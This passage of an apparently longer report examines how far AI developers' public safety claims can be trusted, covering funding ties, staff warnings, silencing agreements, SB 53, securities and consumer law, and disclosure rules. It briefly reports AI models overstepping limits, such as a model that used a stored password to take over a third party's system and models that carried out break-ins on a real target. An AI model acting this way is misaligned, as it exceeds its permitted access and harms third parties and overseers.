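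The ties are close, though. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, commenters named Moskovitz and Tallinn as early investors in Anthropic. A commenter, apparently Tallinn, replied that the company would have raised the money anyway, but that pointing to investors who shared its concern for safety may have helped it recruit. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A group funded by Open Philanthropy wasn't taking Anthropic's money, but it might still have hesitated to offend people close to its main donor.

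The claim could become more accurate. At the offer price, the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is worth about $120 billion. If they gave away 5% of that each year, and a tenth of each year's giving went to AI safety, the field would receive $600 million a year, probably more than all its donors gave in any year before 2025. METR's policy on payments for evaluations wouldn't by itself rule out gifts from the founders or from employees who became rich on Anthropic shares, so an evaluator would need a separate policy for those gifts.

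It is harder to check whether money has kept critics quiet, since nobody publishes the criticism they decided to withhold. Some groups do criticise Anthropic. METR called its evidence inadequate, and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has attacked its strategy. The Future of Life Institute, whose largest gift came from elsewhere, ranked Anthropic first among developers, so a favourable view of the company doesn't need a financial explanation. A better test would compare what groups said about similar failures at Anthropic and OpenAI before and after those groups received money linked to Anthropic.

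The Center for AI Safety has its own interests in this dispute. It organised the MisAnthropic Statement and made the funding claim in a newsletter co-written by Dan Hendrycks, who has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. It also received more than $9 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. The Center now attacks Anthropic openly, which shows that such grants don't always keep recipients silent, though it may no longer need the money.

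Anthropic's founders could reduce the problem by borrowing from the Gujarat experiment. They could put their donations for AI safety into a common fund and let trustees whom they can't appoint or remove decide who receives the money. A group that criticised Anthropic would have less reason to fear losing its next grant. But until the fund sold its Anthropic shares, every group it supported would still lose money if a safety scandal drove down their price.

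## Staff warnings and legal liability for misleading safety statements

Employees see the internal arguments and early drafts as well as what a developer agrees to show outside evaluators, so they are better placed to know whether the company believes what it publishes. Several have warned the public about their employers, but most of them objected to what the company was doing and did not accuse it of hiding anything.

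### What staff have said

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he denied his warning was a "marketing stunt". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities, but tests of today's models don't address Coxon's worry about future ones.

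Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon. He said that the risk from current models was low, but that he feared AI systems building more capable successors. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced models, added in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going.

None of the three said that Anthropic had published something false, and Hubinger's view of current models matches the company's August rating. The three people's statements are good evidence that some senior staff fear the technology more than a reader of Anthropic's marketing would guess. They are much weaker evidence that any particular safety claim is wrong.

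Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several crises at once. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for both him and the organisation to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Sharma gave no example of a decision that went wrong, so outsiders can't check his complaint.

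In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated serious mental health problems among ChatGPT users and would relax some restrictions, including those on erotica for adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, replied in *The New York Times* that the company should prove that it had mitigated them. OpenAI had just estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of planning suicide, which is about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million users. Adler welcomed the figure but noted that OpenAI hadn't published earlier rates for comparison.

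OpenAI did compare its models, and reported that an update had cut undesirable answers in such conversations by 65% to 80%. This supports the conclusion that the model behaved better in OpenAI's tests, but it doesn't show that fewer users were in distress, so Adler's objection is still valid. He accused OpenAI of claiming more than it had shown, which he could do without inside knowledge.

The dispute over OpenAI's economic research comes closest to a staff account of concealment. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left after telling colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects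 but should also build solutions, because it puts AI into the world. OpenAI said it had widened the team's work and hired a chief economist.

Most of these sources were anonymous, and a company can have an honest reason to drop a weak study. The research also concerned jobs rather than catastrophes. Someone with access could settle the question by listing the studies the team finished and checking whether the unpublished ones had more pessimistic findings.

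Resignations are also a biased sample. People who leave in protest are more alarmed than the average employee, while those who stay usually have to consider how speaking out would affect their shares and colleagues. The number of public warnings therefore doesn't show what most staff believe.

### Agreements that kept staff quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms made the sample even less reliable. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing employees had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign.

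Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. This doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive may sign papers he hasn't read closely. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

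Anthropic had included similar promises in some severance agreements. After a critic revealed this in mid-2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had never tied the promises to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. Critics called that description false, saying the agreements had plainly required secrecy and that Anthropic had refused at least one request to change the terms.

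Anthropic's threat was weaker because departing employees who refused to sign lost severance pay rather than shares they already owned. Its later Responsible Scaling Policy promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself. But both companies stopped only after outsiders learned of the practice. Until then, anyone reassured by former employees' silence could not have known that some of them had agreed to be silent.

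Employees can be fired for speaking out even if no contract forbids it. Most American whistleblower laws cover people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, and building a dangerous model may be neither. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

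The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer who noticed that a filter was off might not be protected. A safety researcher who posted her concerns on X, as Coxon did, would not be protected either. A federal law could widen this protection or override it. According to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said the company's draft federal bill would let states keep their whistleblower laws.

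### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also deals with safety claims more directly than any other law. It forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A risk counts as catastrophic if one of a few listed causes, such as a model's help with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

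The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a developer that tested carefully but was still wrong. Sincere belief without good reason is not enough, so the ban covers some overconfidence and motivated reasoning as well as deliberate lies.

Anthropic's February weapons rating shows how the test might work. Nobody has shown that the company knew its filters were off on the contractor platforms, so it probably acted in good faith. It is harder to say whether it was reasonable to rely on the filters without checking where they ran. Anthropic could argue that the error was not material because the rating moved only one step, from "very low" to "low".

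Another candidate is Anthropic's letter to Congress, which described its models' break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked this back, according to a list by Nathan Calvin that thezvi reprinted. Anthropic had already reported that one model recognised a real target and carried on, which makes the letter look too reassuring. But the letter offered an interpretation, and the incidents were far too small to count as catastrophic.

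Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban, and large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns that much in less than eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, and the bad publicity would probably cost it more than the penalty.

The first public complaint under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. It said OpenAI hadn't put these in place and had misled the public about complying. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

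OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, which weakens its defence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and the complaint apparently led to no public ruling. OpenAI could fix the problem for the next model by rewriting the sentence, which would make its framework clearer but perhaps less demanding.

### What investors can sue over

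Investors can recover far more than $1 million. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, they must prove that the company made a statement that was false or that misled by leaving something out. The misstated or omitted fact must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have cared about it. The company must have known the statement was misleading or been reckless about it, a state of mind lawyers call scienter. Investors must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out.

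The Supreme Court has told judges to decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. A 1% chance of a $100 billion loss could therefore be material. But the law measures harm to shareholders, so a danger that falls mainly on other people matters only if it would also hurt the share price.

Even a false statement may be too vague to sue over. Courts call such statements puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Anthropic's answer to Coxon, that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, is probably puffery. A claim such as "Our filters run on every platform" can be checked, so it is not puffery.

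A company can also defend itself by presenting its claim as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes it is obeying the law without having asked a lawyer. A developer would be in a similar position if it told investors it considered a risk "very low" without having checked whether its safeguards were on.

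Under a 1995 statute, investors generally can't sue over a listed company's forward-looking statement if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't show that the company knew it was false. The statute doesn't cover statements of present fact or statements made in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore has less protection for the forecasts in its prospectus than it will have for those in later reports, though courts also give some weight to warnings under an older doctrine of their own.

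Warnings can also mislead if they present something that has already happened as only a risk. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue over this. Developers therefore have good reason to disclose past accidents along with possible ones. Anthropic's IPO filing describes how an early model found a stored password and used it to take control of a third party's system, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*.

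Courts have so far dealt mostly with companies that exaggerated their AI's abilities, a practice known as "AI washing". A law firm's note on Mondaq describes how a federal court in California dismissed investors' suit against a software company. Some of the company's statements were forecasts with adequate warnings, and others, such as "we feel good about our ability to compete", were too vague to support a claim. The investors cited insiders who said the products fell short, but they didn't identify a single feature that failed to work as claimed or show that executives knew the statements were false.

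Specific claims carry more legal risk. In 2023, a court in Ohio allowed investors to continue suing the lender Upstart over some of its statements comparing its AI model with traditional credit scores. Prosecutors in New York have charged executives of two private companies with fraud for allegedly inventing AI capabilities. None of these cases was about catastrophic risk, but a court would probably treat an exaggerated safety claim the same way.

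The MisAnthropic Statement accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win investors' confidence, according to Mint. That resembles a fraud claim, but to win one under Rule 10b-5, an investor would have to identify a false statement and prove scienter. Suing over the prospectus is easier because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for a material false statement of fact in it, even if the mistake was innocent.

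The starting point for Section 11 damages is how far the share price has fallen below the offer price. Anthropic's shares ended their first day above the $83 offer price, so buyers would have had nothing to claim then. If a false safety statement caused the shares to fall to $70, the loss would be $13 on each of 980 million shares, or about $12.7 billion.

| Law | Careful, honest mistake | Sincere but careless claim | Knowing falsehood |
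|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Exempt | Violation | Violation |
| Rule 10b-5 | No liability | Liability only if reckless | Liability |
| Section 11 | The company is liable for a false fact, but rarely for a sincere opinion | The same, though an opinion without a proper basis may mislead | Liability |
| Consumer protection by the FTC | Possible violation | Violation | Violation |

The table assumes that the claim is material and falls within the law in question.

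### Claims made to the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can show that a claim is deceptive without proving intent. The claim must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and it must matter to their decisions. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general text, the tool was 53% accurate.

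A developer that advertises a jailbreak success rate from its own tests could face the same scrutiny. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim and has to begin by ordering it to stop. It would also have to show that consumers cared about a statement in a system card that few of them read.

In October 2026, the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Almazora writes that the demand to Anthropic covers consumer protection, privacy and data protection, and the safety and security of its products. Anthropic must answer the demand, but it isn't an accusation. Its main value to outsiders may be that the FTC can compare internal documents with published claims.

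States have their own consumer laws and have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and a coalition of attorneys general opened an investigation into the company. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general*. On 14 October, eight states filed separate suits. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* summarises their shared allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the suits focus on children and other vulnerable users.

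Harm to individual users is easier to prove in court than a small chance of catastrophe, because there are victims and chat records. But the states also want judges to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Florida wants outside oversight of any new model, and that request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI pointed to its pause in training and said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

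### The suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the four non-profits are relying on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

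The law allows private groups to sue only if they have lost money or property. The four groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim isn't hopeless. Persuading a judge to halt an entire industry will be much harder, particularly when the worst harm hasn't happened yet.

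The suit differs from a case about misleading statements because the plaintiffs use the companies' warnings as evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. The plaintiffs allege that the executives believed this and kept building. A developer's lawyer could conclude that executives should stop giving numerical estimates of the risk.

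### Reporting duties and audits

Disclosure laws make such silence harder, because they require companies to publish or report certain facts.

| Law | Whom it binds | From when | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for large ones | January 2026 | The public sees frameworks and release reports, and the state receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
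| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | The public sees safety frameworks, and the state receives incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts |

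SB 53 doesn't require an audit. A large developer has to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it can lawfully report that it used none. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies each type of redaction and keeps the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later use that text to check whether the redactions hid an awkward result.

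The European rules have larger penalties. The Commission can fine a provider for violations including supplying misleading information, up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of annual turnover is about $2 billion.

Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills from 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with audits. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving a certified developer a defence against lawsuits over harm its model caused. This would have rewarded developers for submitting to inspection, but it could also have protected the developer of a dangerous model that a lenient body had passed. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

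Securities law offers another model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires top executives of listed companies to personally certify their financial reports. Many companies must also have an auditor check the controls that produce the numbers. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues for similar rules on critical AI safety controls. An executive who had to certify that the biological filters were running everywhere would probably have asked someone to check. However, AI auditors don't yet have agreed standards for such work, as accountants do.

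The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems and safety practices that employees have, which suggests that it has begun to carry out its September pledge. This access is voluntary, and no law requires Anthropic to continue it if the researchers find something embarrassing.

### Truer statements or vaguer ones

Liability should make a company check its claims more carefully, but the company can also avoid liability by claiming less. Suppose a specific safety claim would bring a developer $10 million more in sales than a vague one, but the developer would lose $500 million in court if the claim proved false. The developer can expect to gain from the specific claim only if it is more than 98% sure the claim is true. A developer that is 95% sure would make the vague claim instead, and readers would lose a claim that was probably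 true.

A good-faith exception changes this. If careful testing cut the developer's expected payment for a mistake to a fifth, the developer would gain from making the claim whenever it was more than 90% sure the claim was true. The exception therefore encourages specific claims as well as careful ones, but it does not help people harmed by an honest mistake.

Research on financial disclosure is mixed on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose more or less. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology companies published more forecasts after Congress protected forward-looking statements in 1995. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. But Naughton and colleagues (2019) found that foreign companies volunteered less information after the Supreme Court made them harder to sue in 2010, which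 suggests that the threat of lawsuits had led them to disclose more. Vagueness is even safer for an AI developer than for a company forecasting profits, because profit forecasts prove right or wrong within months, while a claim about catastrophe may never be tested.

There are signs of the same problem in AI. In a list that thezvi reprinted, Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin considers the separate document weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If a law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it. A regulator can limit this by requiring the framework to state, for example, how many versions the developer tested and which safeguards were running where.

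A developer that investigates its own failures creates evidence for the people who sue it. In American courts, a customer who falls on a shop's broken stair generally can't use the shop's later repair to prove that it was negligent, because otherwise owners might leave stairs broken. Most courts don't apply this rule to the investigation that led to the repair. Lawmakers could extend the rule to risk reports so that developers would have less to fear from publishing bad news, but people harmed by a model would then lose some of the best evidence of what its developer knew.
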